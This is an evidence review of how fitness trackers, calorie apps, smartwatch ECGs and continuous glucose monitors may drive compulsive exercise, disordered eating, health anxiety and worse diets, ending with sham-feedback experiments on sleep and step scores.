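Exercise is compulsive when a person feels unable to stop and carries on despite injury, illness or harm to the rest of their life. The tracker's target is usually a daily total, such as steps or calories burned, sometimes with a streak that resets after one missed day. Pacing the bedroom at eleven at night to reach 10,000 steps is not necessarily a sign of illness. It is more worrying if someone can't rest a sprained ankle, or exercises to make up for having eaten.

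There is little direct evidence that trackers cause compulsive exercise, and somewhat more that they cause guilt. *Living well?* (Sheen, Porter and colleagues, 2025), a study from University College London and Loughborough University, searched posts on X (formerly Twitter) for unintended effects of five of the highest-earning fitness apps. The researchers collected 58,881 posts and used software to pick out the 13,799 that contained negative words. Most of these were about MyFitnessPal, a calorie-counting app. A second program sorted the negative posts into ten topics by which words occurred together. The researchers read 20 typical posts from each topic, discarded four topics and interpreted the other six.

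Some users were ashamed to log a takeaway, and others were tired of the reminders to log. One user missed a day just before reaching a 100-day logging streak, and the count reset to zero. A runner whose phone died during a personal-best half marathon wrote that the missing record "Shouldn't matter… (but does)". Another user planned a gym visit after logging a large lunch. One reported that the app's plan for reaching their goal weight required eating minus 700 calories a day.

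Other people gave up. One exercised hard and logged carefully for a day, saw no difference, and went back to eating biscuit spread from the jar. Giving up is almost the opposite of compulsion, and a company could easily miss it because people who stop logging no longer appear in its data.

Complaints like these help identify what kinds of harm to look for, and they include people who would never volunteer for a study, but they can't show how common the harm is. People tend to post when something has annoyed or amused them, so the fact that the 13,799 posts are 23% of those collected doesn't mean that the apps upset 23% of users. The software also classified words without their context. Sheen and colleagues acknowledge that it may have treated "loss" as negative, which is a problem in posts about weight loss. Two of the discarded topics consisted of automatic posts announcing how much weight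 someone had lost. Many of the remaining posts were jokes, and posts seldom describe the person's eating or exercise before they installed the app.

Surveys provide a little more evidence of compulsion. In *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, 41 young people reported a bad experience with an app, and 15 of them described obsessive calorie counting or logging. One respondent reported "Purposefully taking time away from studying and social activities to exercise". *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (2025) cites a survey of 95 people in which almost half reported guilt, social isolation because of their diet and fitness routines, and a feeling that the app controlled them. The review also found that more than half of the studies it covered reported negative outcomes. Because this figure counts studies rather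 than users, and several of the studies set out to look for harm, it is weak evidence of how many users are harmed.

The strongest link with illness comes from a study by O'Loughlin, summarised in the systematic review *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology* (2025). People with an eating disorder diagnosis were five times more likely than others to have used an activity tracker in the past year. But this could be because trackers made people ill or because people who already felt driven to exercise bought trackers.

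The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of it. The same devices get the average wearer to walk only perhaps ten more minutes a day, so a tracker is unlikely to create a compulsion by itself. It can more plausibly worsen an existing one by giving the person a total to beat and a reason never to take a day off. But a tracker can easily be the source of guilt over a missed goal, because people rarely mind breaking a 97-day streak unless an app is counting the days.

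### Calorie counting and eating disorders

A calorie app compares what a person has eaten with a daily maximum but sets no minimum, so someone with anorexia can meet this target every day while starving. The warning sign is increasingly strict eating, such as refusing any food whose calories the person can't look up, or avoiding meals with other people.

The main clinical study is a 2017 survey by Levinson, Fewell and Brosof of 105 people with a diagnosed eating disorder, about three-quarters of whom had used MyFitnessPal. According to *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, 83% of the 78 users said the app had contributed at least somewhat to their eating disorder, and 30% said it had contributed very much. The abstract of the original paper gives 73% instead of 83%. Users who said the app had contributed also restricted their food more and were more concerned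 about their weight and shape.

Everyone in that survey was already ill, so it can't be used to estimate how many app users develop an eating disorder. It also relied on people's own judgement of what caused their illness. "Contributed" could mean that the app started the disorder, made it worse or hindered recovery, and these have different implications for a developer.

*Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours* (Eikey, 2021) gives a better idea of how an app might worsen an eating disorder. Eikey asked 24 university women with eating disorders to use an app while thinking aloud, and then interviewed them. They reported that the apps triggered and worsened their symptoms by focusing heavily on numbers, encouraging overuse and giving certain kinds of feedback. They also described becoming fixated on the numbers. These accounts are detailed and come from the people best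 placed to notice such effects, but they may not apply to men or older users.

The same pattern appears, more weakly, in studies of people without a diagnosis. Simpson and Mazzeo surveyed 493 college students in 2017 and found that those who used calorie trackers worried more about eating and restricted their food more. Part of this result is almost inevitable, because logging calories is one of the ways people restrict their food.

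O'Loughlin's study, which found much more use of activity trackers among people with eating disorders, found no more use of diet trackers after accounting for demographic differences. This counts against the view that calorie apps are a common cause of eating disorders. It doesn't rule it out, because the study asked about the past year, and some patients may have deleted the app before then on a clinician's advice.

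Some people with disordered eating also believe that a calorie app helps them. *Desire to Be Underweight* examined the forums of a weight-loss app and found 13 users with a goal weight in the underweight range who had described how the app affected their disordered eating. Nine wrote that it reduced the problem and five that it made it worse, with one person in both groups. All seven who listed bingeing among their symptoms said that the app helped. Four of the five who reported harm described anorexia, purging or controlling their food intake. The sample is tiny, and people whom the app had harmed badly may have left the forum. The pattern still makes sense, because a calorie limit can give someone who binges a reason to stop, while someone who already eats too little needs a reason to eat more.

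Their belief that the app helped is not very reassuring either. One of the nine had a body mass index of 13.1 and was aiming for 12.6, when anything below 18.5 counts as underweight. If the company had asked this person whether its app was helping, the answer would have been yes.

Overall, the clinical evidence supports the idea that apps worsen existing eating disorders more than the idea that they cause new ones, mainly because nearly all of it comes from people who were already ill or at risk. A few of the young people surveyed described becoming obsessive through using MyFitnessPal, so an app may sometimes start the problem. Randomised studies of calorie-app use can better test this. For people with no history of eating disorders, recording food can be a useful part of losing weight. Both groups in the IDEA trial recorded their food, and both weighed less two years later.

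### Repeated heart checking

Many smartwatches can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, in about 30 seconds. Software then labels the recording, for example as normal, inconclusive or possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The label is a proxy for having a safe heart. The wearer can't do much to change the label, but they can always take another recording.

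Rosman and colleagues described the best-known case in 2020. A 70-year-old woman took 916 ECGs with her watch in the year after she learned that she had atrial fibrillation, an average of two and a half a day. The Verge's *Smartwatch-induced health anxiety led one woman to run 916 ECGs* (2021) reports that she also saw a healthcare provider 12 times, although she had no physical symptoms that warranted this. Her clinicians diagnosed new health anxiety. Lindsey Rosman, who works in cardiology at the University of North Carolina, told The Verge that many patients were upset by harmless readings, such as an alert for a fast heartbeat during exercise or a recording that the watch could not classify. These patients took the readings as signs of danger and checked more often. The woman also recorded more ECGs whenever she received a notification.

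For comparison, *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* (2026) followed 20 patients after a procedure that scars small areas of the heart to stop the irregular rhythm. On average, each patient recorded 180 ECGs over a year, and the most anyone recorded was 453, about half the woman's total. About 5% of their recordings were inconclusive. At that rate, 916 recordings would include about 47 inconclusive ones, or nearly one a week. So someone who is frightened by an inconclusive result and checks more often will get more of them, even if their heart is no worse.

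Harm can also develop in a single night. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a healthy 27-year-old man in Switzerland who had stabbing chest pain after a sports competition. The pain changed when he moved, which suggests a strained muscle more than a heart attack. He took repeated ECGs with his watch, misread the unremarkable traces, panicked and went to an emergency department. He had bought the watch to check his heart after news coverage of a Danish footballer's cardiac arrest during a match.

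The two cases differ on whether the device seems to have started the problem. The man was worried about his heart before he owned the watch, which then gave him something to misinterpret. The woman's anxiety was new, and the timing of her recordings suggests that the notifications were at least keeping it going. But she had also just learned that she had a heart condition, which is frightening in itself. Without a watch, she might still have taken her pulse many times a day, but there would have been no record of how often.

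*Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman, Lampert and colleagues, 2024) tried to find out how widespread such problems are. It compared 83 patients with atrial fibrillation who used a wearable with 89 who didn't. The patients' average age was 73. Wearable users monitored their symptoms more, were more preoccupied with them and were more concerned about their treatment. Over nine months, they also had more tests and procedures for their heart rhythm, and they phoned and messaged their clinics more.

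Also according to the paper's abstract, 20% of wearable users felt anxious and always contacted their doctors in response to notifications of an irregular rhythm. UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* reports these as two separate results. One in five users felt intense fear and anxiety when they got a notification, and a similar share routinely contacted a doctor about an abnormal ECG. Each group is about 17 people, and the two groups may not be the same people. Only the fear is clearly harmful, since calling a doctor about an abnormal ECG is often sensible.

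UNC School of Medicine overstates the findings when it presents the study as the first to show that wearables can "significantly amplify anxiety" in these patients, because the patients, like the people in the sleep surveys, had chosen whether to use a device. Rosman and colleagues matched the two groups when comparing their use of care, but matching can't fully correct for that choice. The extra procedures included ablations, which doctors don't perform just to reassure someone, so some of the wearable users may have had worse atrial fibrillation, or their watches may have picked up episodes that needed treatment. UNC acknowledges that it is unclear whether the patients who responded to alerts needed to see a doctor, and Rosman and colleagues call for randomised trials.

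A larger study, *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021), found a similar difference in the use of care. It compared 348 wearable users who had atrial fibrillation with matched patients drawn from nearly 16,000 others with the condition. The wearable users had more contact with the health system than patients with similar pulse rates. Before matching, they were younger, healthier and less deprived, so poor health doesn't obviously explain the extra care, though better-off patients may find it easier to see a doctor. The extra care had no visible benefit for pulse rate, which is only one sign of how well treatment is working.

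However, smartwatch ECGs can find serious problems. *A Prospective Real-World Study Evaluating the Feasibility and Diagnostic Yield* (2026) covers 256 patients with a history of heart disease. Apple Watch recordings identified all 40 patients with an abnormally slow heartbeat and all 64 with an abnormally fast one. Two of those 64 had ventricular tachycardia, which can be fatal.

Watches can also find undiagnosed atrial fibrillation. EBSCO's *Apple to Oranges* describes the EQUAL trial, which randomly assigned 437 Dutch patients aged 65 or over with a raised risk of stroke to six months of smartwatch monitoring or usual care. The watches significantly improved detection, according to ICT&Health's *Smartwatches significantly improve detection of atrial fibrillation*. Detection matters because the condition often causes no symptoms, and people who know they have it can take drugs that prevent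 strokes.

The patients in EQUAL could learn something important from one abnormal recording, but the woman who took 916 recordings already knew she had atrial fibrillation, so she could learn very little from most of them. A person's reason for checking is therefore a better guide to harm than the number of recordings alone. Twenty ECGs taken during a month of unexplained palpitations may help a doctor make a diagnosis, but twenty taken in an evening without symptoms probably won't.

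Even useful monitoring can frighten patients. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* (2025), patients felt safer when the watch's software labelled a recording normal and sometimes became anxious when it labelled one abnormal. They thought having a clinician follow their recordings remotely could reassure them after an abnormal result, but they did not consider it essential.

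## Recognising harm from glucose monitors in people without diabetes

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) gives its wearer readings all day, as a heart tracker can, but many of the big changes follow a meal, so people tend to respond by changing what they eat. People with diabetes may need the readings to adjust their insulin, but people without diabetes now buy the same technology as a wellness product. Because of the readings, some of them may cut out or come to fear foods that are good for them. Distinguishing this from a sensible change of diet requires knowing how much the readings reveal about health.

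### What the sensor measures and what its makers promise

A CGM measures glucose in the fluid just under the skin, and software uses that reading to estimate the level in the blood. Science News' *Measure blood sugar with a grain of salt* explains that a small needle inserts the sensor into this fluid, which glucose enters from the blood.

Blood glucose rises after meals in healthy people too. The body breaks carbohydrates down into glucose, which enters the blood, and the hormone insulin then helps move it into cells that use or store it. Stress, poor sleep and hard exercise can also raise blood glucose.

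Dexcom (2024) announced on 5 March 2024 that the American regulator, the FDA, had cleared its Stelo, the first over-the-counter continuous glucose monitor. Stelo is for adults who don't use insulin, including people without diabetes who want to see how diet and exercise affect their glucose. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record for a rival product, Abbott's Lingo, gives a decision date of 29 May 2024.

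The makers promise benefits as well as information. Abbott (2024) said that Lingo's coaching would help people "retrain their metabolism", and Lingo's website links steady glucose to more energy and better sleep, mood and focus. Abbott also cited a finding that only 12% of Americans are metabolically healthy. That figure combines five indicators, so someone with normal glucose can still be classed as metabolically unhealthy.

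Lingo also sets a target. Its software detects rises in glucose, which the company calls spikes, and gives each one points for its height and duration. The day's total is the Lingo Count. Lingo's *Do you offer coaching* describes advice designed to keep the user within a daily limit, and the company says this target "will get harder to hit each week". Three of its staff, Stiehl, Koenck and McKenzie (2025), describe the target more mildly in *What is Lingo Count*. They write that the suggested target is at the lower end of what is typical for the user, that it is always one the user has achieved before, and that the user can change it. They add that spikes are normal and that the goal isn't to eliminate them.

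### What is normal without diabetes

The usual reference range for glucose is 70 to 140 mg/dL (3.9 to 7.8 mmol/L). In *Defining Continuous Glucose Monitor Time in Range in a Large, Community-Based Cohort*, Spartano, Sultana and colleagues (2024) measured how much time people spend in this range. Participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study, wore a Dexcom sensor for at least a week without seeing the readings. The researchers used blood tests to separate people with normal glucose from people with prediabetes, in which glucose is raised but not enough for a diagnosis of diabetes.

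| | Normal glucose (560 people) | Prediabetes (463 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 115 mg/dL | 123 mg/dL |
| Time between 70 and 140 mg/dL | 87% | 77% |
| Time above 140 mg/dL | 3.0 hours a day | 5.4 hours a day |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 19 minutes a day | 48 minutes a day |
| People above 180 mg/dL for more than about half an hour a day | 21% | 42% |

People with normal blood tests spent about three hours a day above the supposed limit, and most of them went above 180 mg/dL at some point. Earlier, smaller studies found that healthy adults stayed in range 93–97% of the time. Spartano and colleagues note that one of those studies used the same sensor, but its participants were younger, did not have obesity and calibrated the sensor by hand. Age and weight explain only part of the gap, because even the Framingham participants who were under 60 and not obese spent more than two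 and a half hours a day out of range.

A healthy person who relies on the marketing could easily conclude that they are unhealthy. Lingo tells readers that being out of range for 30 minutes to two hours a day is typical, and that people with tighter control aim for 70 to 100 mg/dL. The average healthy person in Framingham, at 115 mg/dL, would probably be above that tighter range for most of the day.

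Single readings can be more alarming. In *Continuous Glucose Measurements for Diet Monitoring in Healthy Adults* (2025), three of 48 healthy participants had at least one reading above 200 mg/dL, a level doctors associate with diabetes. In Framingham, one in five people with normal glucose had at least one reading below 40 mg/dL, which would be an emergency if real. Many of these low readings were probably errors, because lying on a sensor can distort them. Stelo and Lingo presumably don't display numbers that low, since Abbott describes another of its products as the first over-the-counter CGM to cover 40 to 400 mg/dL.

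### Whether the reading is right

In *Continuous glucose monitor overestimates glycemia* (2025), Hutchins, Betts and colleagues tested an Abbott sensor on 15 healthy adults in Bath, England. On seven visits, each person had a glucose drink, fruit or a version of a fruit smoothie, and the researchers compared the sensor with fingerprick blood samples over the next two hours. The sensor read about 16 mg/dL too high on average, both before and after eating. This pushed many ordinary peaks above 140 mg/dL, so the sensor overstated the time spent above that level nearly fourfold. The error also differed between people, so no single correction would work for everyone.

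The sensor was better at measuring how far glucose rose from its starting point. Its average for the total rise matched the fingerprick result almost exactly after the glucose drink, but was nearly a third too high after a commercial smoothie. Innocent Drinks, a smoothie maker, funded the study and would presumably welcome that result. The company had no part in the design or analysis, though, and the sensor read too high at the peak after everything tested, including plain glucose.

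Some of the three hours above 140 mg/dL in Framingham may therefore be sensor error too. Spartano and colleagues used a different brand of sensor and had no blood samples taken at the same time as its readings, so they couldn't check. The cause makes little difference to a worried user, because a healthy person wearing that sensor would see the three hours either way.

Different brands can also rank the same meals differently. In a 2020 study by Howard, Guo and Hall, 16 healthy adults wore two brands at once. *Imprecision nutrition* (Hengist, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between the two. This means the sensors disagreed about which meal raised glucose more for about 28% of pairs of meals, so someone choosing between two breakfasts could get the opposite advice from another brand. Mass General, a Boston hospital, overstates the disagreement by describing the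 rankings as about 50% discordant, which would mean the sensors agreed no more often than chance.

A larger study by Merino, Linenberg and colleagues (2022), *Validity of continuous glucose monitoring for categorizing glycemic responses to diet*, was more favourable. It had 360 people wear two sensors of the same brand and 34 people wear two different brands. By the same arithmetic, the sensors gave opposite answers for about 6% of pairs of meals when the brands matched and 16% when they didn't. Several of the researchers worked for ZOE, a company that sells personalised nutrition programmes, so the result suits their employer. The study is still good evidence that the sensors are consistent, but not that they are correct, since two sensors of one brand can both read 16 mg/dL too high.

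### Whether the same meal gives the same reading

Advice such as "avoid this breakfast" assumes that the breakfast will have a similar effect next time. *Imprecision nutrition* (Hengist, Ong and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the Hengist study, tested this in 30 adults without diabetes who lived in a research hospital and were offered each meal twice, usually a week apart. The correlation between the two responses was only about 0.45. Averaged over the two hours after eating, they could easily differ by as much as 30 mg/dL. A person's responses to the same meal varied about as much as their responses to different meals.

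The calculation behind that last finding compared different meals of the same kind within one diet, such as seven low-fat breakfasts, so it doesn't rule out that a sensor can distinguish an omelette from a stack of pancakes. In the 2023 version of the study, the third of meals with the biggest responses were about 100–130% above average in the first week and about 60% above average in the second. A large spike therefore partly reflected the meal, but roughly half of its apparent size was chance.

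People in the study could eat as much as they liked, which might have explained the variation. But when Hengist and colleagues looked only at pairs of meals with nearly the same calories, the results barely changed. Merino and colleagues, who view the sensors more favourably, also found that responses to the same meal on different days varied by about 30%.

Ruchi Mathur, an endocrinologist quoted by Science News, suggests that a curious patient might eat a tuna sandwich on white bread one day and on wheat bread the next. That is a reasonable way to explore, but one try of each can't settle much. If the true difference in glucose were 10 mg/dL, the variation Hengist and colleagues found implies that the person would need to eat each sandwich about ten times to be fairly sure which raised their glucose more. At one sandwich a day, that would take 20 days, which is longer than the 14-day maximum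 life of a Lingo sensor.

Chance also affects whether a user meets a daily target. Suppose an app sets a glucose limit that the user stays under on only one day in four. If they change nothing, they will exceed it on the other three, and they may blame whatever they ate.

### Whether a flatter curve improves health

Even a perfect glucose reading would be a proxy for health, though there are decent reasons to think the two are related. Giosuè, Skantze and colleagues (2025) note in *Association of the glucose patterns after a single non-standardized meal* that people without diabetes whose glucose rises more after meals have a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. Hutchins and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers infused glucose into healthy people to hold their level near 140 mg/dL. Within days, their bodies responded less well to insulin.

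Neither finding shows that flattening the rise after lunch would protect a healthy person. People with large rises may differ in weight, diet or exercise, and any of these could account for their heart disease. The infusions kept glucose high continuously, whereas a meal raises it for an hour or two. In the ACCORD trial of people with type 2 diabetes, more people died when doctors pushed glucose down toward normal, so even a large improvement in glucose levels can accompany worse health.

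Trials of diets provide better evidence, but their results have been modest. Hengist and colleagues cite two randomised trials that compared diets personalised to people's glucose responses with general diet advice. One found small effects, with average glucose within 7 mg/dL of the comparison group and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two or three months, within 0.14 percentage points. The other found no difference in HbA1c or in how much glucose varied. These outcomes are also proxies for health. Spartano and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research had yet to show that CGMs improve health outcomes in people without diabetes.

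A successful programme wouldn't necessarily show that the glucose sensor helped. Commercial programmes can combine the sensor with recipes, food logging and coaching, and people often eat better when someone gives them a plan and asks how it is going. To isolate the sensor's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same programme and let only half of them see their glucose readings.

Lingo's evidence for its product has similar problems. Stiehl and colleagues report that members who reduced their Lingo Count over about three months also had lower average glucose and spent less time above the healthy range. This result is close to circular, because the company calculates the count from glucose and selected the people whose count fell. The website's claims about energy and mood come partly from studies of what people ate. For instance, people on one kind of diet reported 20% less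 fatigue than people on another. A diet might well reduce fatigue, but people can follow it without a sensor.

### The evidence of harm

There is little direct evidence that continuous glucose monitors cause food restriction, anxiety or disordered eating in people without diabetes. Case reports and user surveys provide much less support here than for heart trackers and calorie apps, so the concern is based mainly on warnings and on reasoning about how people might use the numbers.

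Abbott advises people who have or have had an eating disorder to consult a healthcare professional. This sensible advice suggests that the company considers the risk foreseeable, but it isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed. It also relies on customers to follow it, since the product's selling point is that nobody has to see a clinician first. Researchers mostly warn that people will misunderstand the data. Hutchins and colleagues, for example, worry that sensors will mislead people about which foods to choose.

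The lack of reported harm isn't very reassuring, because much of the research could not have detected it. Spartano's and Merino's participants couldn't see their readings, so they couldn't have been upset by them. The FDA's announcement about Stelo mentions infection, skin irritation and pain or discomfort, which a study of a sensor's performance would normally record. Researchers running such a study might never have learned that a participant had stopped eating fruit.

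There are still good reasons to expect some harm. Like a calorie app, the Lingo Count has an upper limit but no lower one, and someone who skips meals will usually have fewer glucose spikes. Lingo advises against restricting food too much, but a user can ignore this and still get a good score.

Random variation could also lead a person to eat fewer and fewer foods. Someone might permanently give up any food the first time it causes a spike. If a bowl of porridge has a one in four chance of causing a spike on a given morning, there is an 82% chance that it will do so at least once in six breakfasts. The person would then give up porridge, and later other foods in the same way. Each decision would seem to be supported by data, and the person would never find out that most bowls of porridge don't cause a spike.

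The most useful warning sign is a growing list of forbidden foods, especially if it includes ordinary ones such as apples, beans or wholemeal bread. Other signs are refusing to eat with friends because the meal might cause a spike, checking the app repeatedly after eating, and exercising to cancel out a reading. Worry could make this worse because stress can raise glucose, but it is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter. Some responses to the graph are reasonable, such as swapping sugary drinks for water and walking after dinner.

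### A flatter curve from a worse diet

In an invented example, a woman with normal blood tests has porridge and a banana for breakfast, a wholemeal sandwich for lunch and an apple in the afternoon. She buys a CGM, which shows a peak of around 150 mg/dL after each of these. She replaces the porridge and banana with bacon and eggs fried in butter, the sandwich with salami and cheese, and the apple with more cheese. With so little carbohydrate, her glucose curve is almost flat, and within a week she is comfortably under her target.

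She also eats about 15 g less fibre a day, which is half of the 30 g that British guidelines recommend for adults. She eats more salt, processed meat and saturated fat. Saturated fat raises LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, but a glucose sensor can't detect cholesterol. If she sees the flat glucose line as proof that the new diet is healthier, she has no reason to get her cholesterol checked.

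Some of the glucose peaks that led to these problems may not have been real. When the volunteers in Bath ate whole fruit, the sensor showed an average peak of 149 mg/dL, while fingerprick samples showed 128. An app that counts anything above 140 as a spike would penalise the fruit because of a measurement error. Lingo's software is more complicated, but Stiehl and colleagues confirm that it typically counts peaks above 140 mg/dL as spikes.

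Lingo wouldn't recommend her diet, since it advises filling half the plate with vegetables and includes fresh fruit and whole grains among the better carbohydrates. She could have flattened her glucose curve by eating lentils and vegetables instead. But the score can't distinguish that diet from hers, which includes bacon and may well be easier to stick to.

This harm is harder to notice than the harm in the sleep example, where the person felt more tired as their score improved. The woman may feel fine, or even lose weight and have more energy, but her long-term health may get worse for years before she has any symptoms. A health assistant that asked her every day how she felt would miss the problem. It would have to ask what she was eating, or suggest a cholesterol test.

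Nicole Spartano, who led the Framingham study, gave Science News a smaller example from her own experience. Her glucose stayed flat when she ate rice quickly and spiked when she chewed it slowly. Going by the graph alone, she would have had a reason to eat too fast, which can lead to overeating, but she knew enough to ignore it.

### The case for using one

The best argument for selling CGMs to people without diabetes is that many of them have prediabetes. In the Framingham study, 39% of participants did, as did 189 of the 406 Asian adults without diabetes in *Integration of Continuous Glucose Monitoring With HbA1c* (2026). Prediabetes usually causes no symptoms, and changes in diet and exercise can delay or prevent diabetes. If a run of high readings prompts someone to get a blood test they would otherwise have put off, the sensor may have helped them a lot.

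As a test for prediabetes, though, a CGM isn't very accurate. The review *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (2026) describes several studies in which people with prediabetes had higher readings on average than people with normal blood tests, but the two groups' readings overlapped. If an app had warned every Framingham participant without diabetes who spent more than about half an hour a day above 180 mg/dL, it would have warned 193 of the 463 people with prediabetes and 118 people whose blood tests were normal.

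Some of those 118 may still have been at risk. Spartano and colleagues suggest that long periods above 180 mg/dL could be an early warning sign that standard tests miss, and a Spanish study of 499 people suggests that CGM data might predict later diabetes. Attempts to find more elaborate patterns have been less successful. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (2026) describes an algorithm that sorted people into three "glucotypes" by how much their glucose varied. When other researchers applied it to a new group, they correctly predicted the type of 107 out of 116 people from average glucose alone. The review reports conflicting evidence on whether CGMs improve the assessment of diabetes risk.

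Doctors don't yet agree on how to read glucose monitor data from people without diabetes. Spartano told Science News that when she asked clinicians whether particular patients' readings called for further tests, they rarely agreed. The FDA tells Stelo users not to make medical decisions from the readings without talking to a healthcare provider, and Lingo isn't intended for diagnosing diabetes. An HbA1c or fasting glucose test is a better first step for someone who wants to know whether they have prediabetes, because doctors use those tests to define the condition.

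A CGM may still help people learn about large effects, such as the difference between a sugary drink and water, or between an evening with a walk and one without. These are easier to distinguish from noise in the readings than the difference between two kinds of bread. People whose blood tests show prediabetes have more reason to try this than people with normal results, and both would do better to repeat a comparison several times before giving up a food.

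## Testing whether the number itself does the harm

In most of the harm described in case reports and surveys, the number may have made the person anxious, or the person may already have been anxious when they bought the tracker. Surveying more users won't settle which, because users choose whether to track. An experiment can settle it if the researchers decide which number each person sees.

### Who chooses to track

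*Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification* (Pan, Reiff and Etkin, 2024) found that people prefer to track behaviours they consider important and controllable. Someone who believes that sleep matters enormously, and that they could fix it by trying, may already have much of the intention and effort that Espie's theory blames for insomnia, even before they see a score.

Poor sleepers also have a reason to buy a sleep tracker. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for a trial discussed below, reports that more people with insomnia now bring their own recordings to sleep clinics. Clinicians would therefore meet many worried tracker owners even if trackers had no effect on anyone.

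People upset by their tracker may also stop using it, so the bias in the Norwegian and Canadian surveys, and in Jahrami and colleagues' case count, could be in either direction.

A low sleep score tends to follow a bad night, so someone who feels awful after seeing a 58 may just have slept badly. Sham feedback separates the effect of seeing the score from the effect of poor sleep. Researchers invent or alter scores, present them as real, and randomly assign people good or bad ones. The groups should then have slept about equally well, so a later difference between them probably comes from the scores they saw. The method works only on people who believe the score, and it requires deceiving them, which is one reason to keep the experiments short.

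In other experiments, everyone wears the same device, but some participants can't see the display. This compares seeing a number with not seeing one, which is closer to the choice a buyer faces than the comparison between a bad number and a good one in most sham experiments.

### Bad news about sleep

Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, built something close to a sleep tracker out of a wrist motion sensor and a pager hidden in a grey plastic box. They told 22 university staff and students with insomnia (average age 21) that the sensor would send a sleep score to the box each morning, but they had fixed the scores in advance. Over three mornings, each person saw a mix of 1 out of 5 ("poor") and 4 out of 5 ("good"). Nobody saw a 5, because people in a pilot test hadn't believed it.

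After a bad score, participants rated their negative thoughts about sleep at about 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.3 after a good one. Their sleepiness averaged 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6. They also watched themselves more closely for signs of tiredness and did more to protect themselves from it by napping, cancelling social plans or exercising less. The sensor recorded 7.2 hours of sleep on the nights before bad scores and 7.3 hours before good ones, so the amount of sleep doesn't explain these differences.

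Part of the effect on negative thoughts was almost guaranteed, because one of the listed thoughts was "I didn't get enough sleep last night", and anyone who believed the box's feedback would agree with it. The naps and cancelled plans are stronger evidence, even though they were self-reported. Such responses could also make the next night worse, since a long nap leaves a person less sleepy at bedtime.

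Semler and Harvey excluded six people who didn't believe the scores, so their result applies only to people who did. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of whether belief matters, but the result would overstate the effect across all of a product's users, some of whom will dismiss a bad score.

Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues (2018), in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, ran a larger experiment with 63 people who had insomnia. Each wore a watch that showed a false sleep-efficiency figure at the time they usually got up. They rated their symptoms just before seeing the figure and again at noon and three o'clock, then came to the laboratory in the evening for more ratings and some computer tests.

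By evening, people who had seen a bad figure felt less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy and tired (d = 0.55) than those who had seen a good one. Here d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. A d of 0.79 means the average person with a good figure would feel more alert than roughly 79% of the people with a bad one, which is a big effect for one number on one morning. With only 63 people, the estimate is rough, and the true d for alertness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3.

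Their measured vigilance, which is how quickly and reliably a person responds to a signal, hardly differed (d = 0.12), even though one group felt much less alert. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result fits a long-standing puzzle that Semler and Harvey describe. People with insomnia consistently report functioning badly during the day, yet most laboratory tests show little impairment. A false number can apparently produce some of the same mismatch between how people feel and how they perform.

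Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, did find an effect on performance. In two studies with 164 people, telling some participants that they had spent 28.7% of the night in REM sleep, and others only 16.2%, affected their scores on cognitive tests. The evidence on performance is therefore mixed, but the evidence is fairly consistent that a bad sleep result makes people with insomnia feel worse, which is a harm even if their reaction times stay the same.

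However, neither experiment in people with insomnia included a group that saw no number, so some of the gap that Gavriloff and colleagues found may come from good news making people feel better. Between getting up and noon, people shown good numbers improved more in mood and alertness, and their sleepiness fell more. If good news accounts for most of the gap, hiding bad numbers would help less than the size of the gap suggests.

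### Whether a bad score spoils the next night

In the orthosomnia cycle described earlier, a low score leads to worry at bedtime, which makes the next night's sleep worse. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) tested the first step directly in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal* and found no effect.

Researchers recruited 54 people who described themselves as good sleepers. After a week of sleep diaries, each person received an email with an invented score. Some got 92 out of 100, in green, with congratulations and a smiling face. Others got 22 out of 100, in red, with an apology and an unhappy face. Among the 46 people with complete data, those with the bad score reported no more racing thoughts at bedtime than those with the good score, either that night or a week later. In the week after the email, sleep rose by about 8 minutes a night in the bad-score group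 and about 13 minutes in the good-score group, according to their diaries, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is mildly reassuring about a single bad score. But participants got only one email in a fortnight, whereas a tracker gives a new score every morning, and Robson and colleagues couldn't tell how long anyone had looked at the email. They also didn't ask about daytime tiredness or alertness, where the effects appeared in the insomnia experiments, so the results don't contradict each other.

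It is also weak evidence that healthy sleepers are immune, because the participants may not have been healthy sleepers. They averaged 9.3 on the Pittsburgh Sleep Quality Index, a questionnaire on which a score above 5 suggests poor sleep. The people with insomnia in Semler and Harvey's experiment averaged 9.6. The participants' diaries also suggested poor sleep, with about ten hours in bed each night for less than eight hours of sleep.

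No experiment covered here shows that bad sleep scores cause poor sleep, but the only direct test was small and used a mild manipulation.

### Step counts that are wrong on purpose

The best sham experiment on activity lasted much longer. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave 162 adults in California an Apple Watch for five weeks. The watch hid their step count for the first week. For the next four weeks, one group saw their true count, another saw a count 40% too low, and a third saw a count 40% too high. A fourth group saw their true count and took a short online lesson on how beliefs about exercise can affect health, which encouraged them to notice everyday activity such as housework and count it as exercise.

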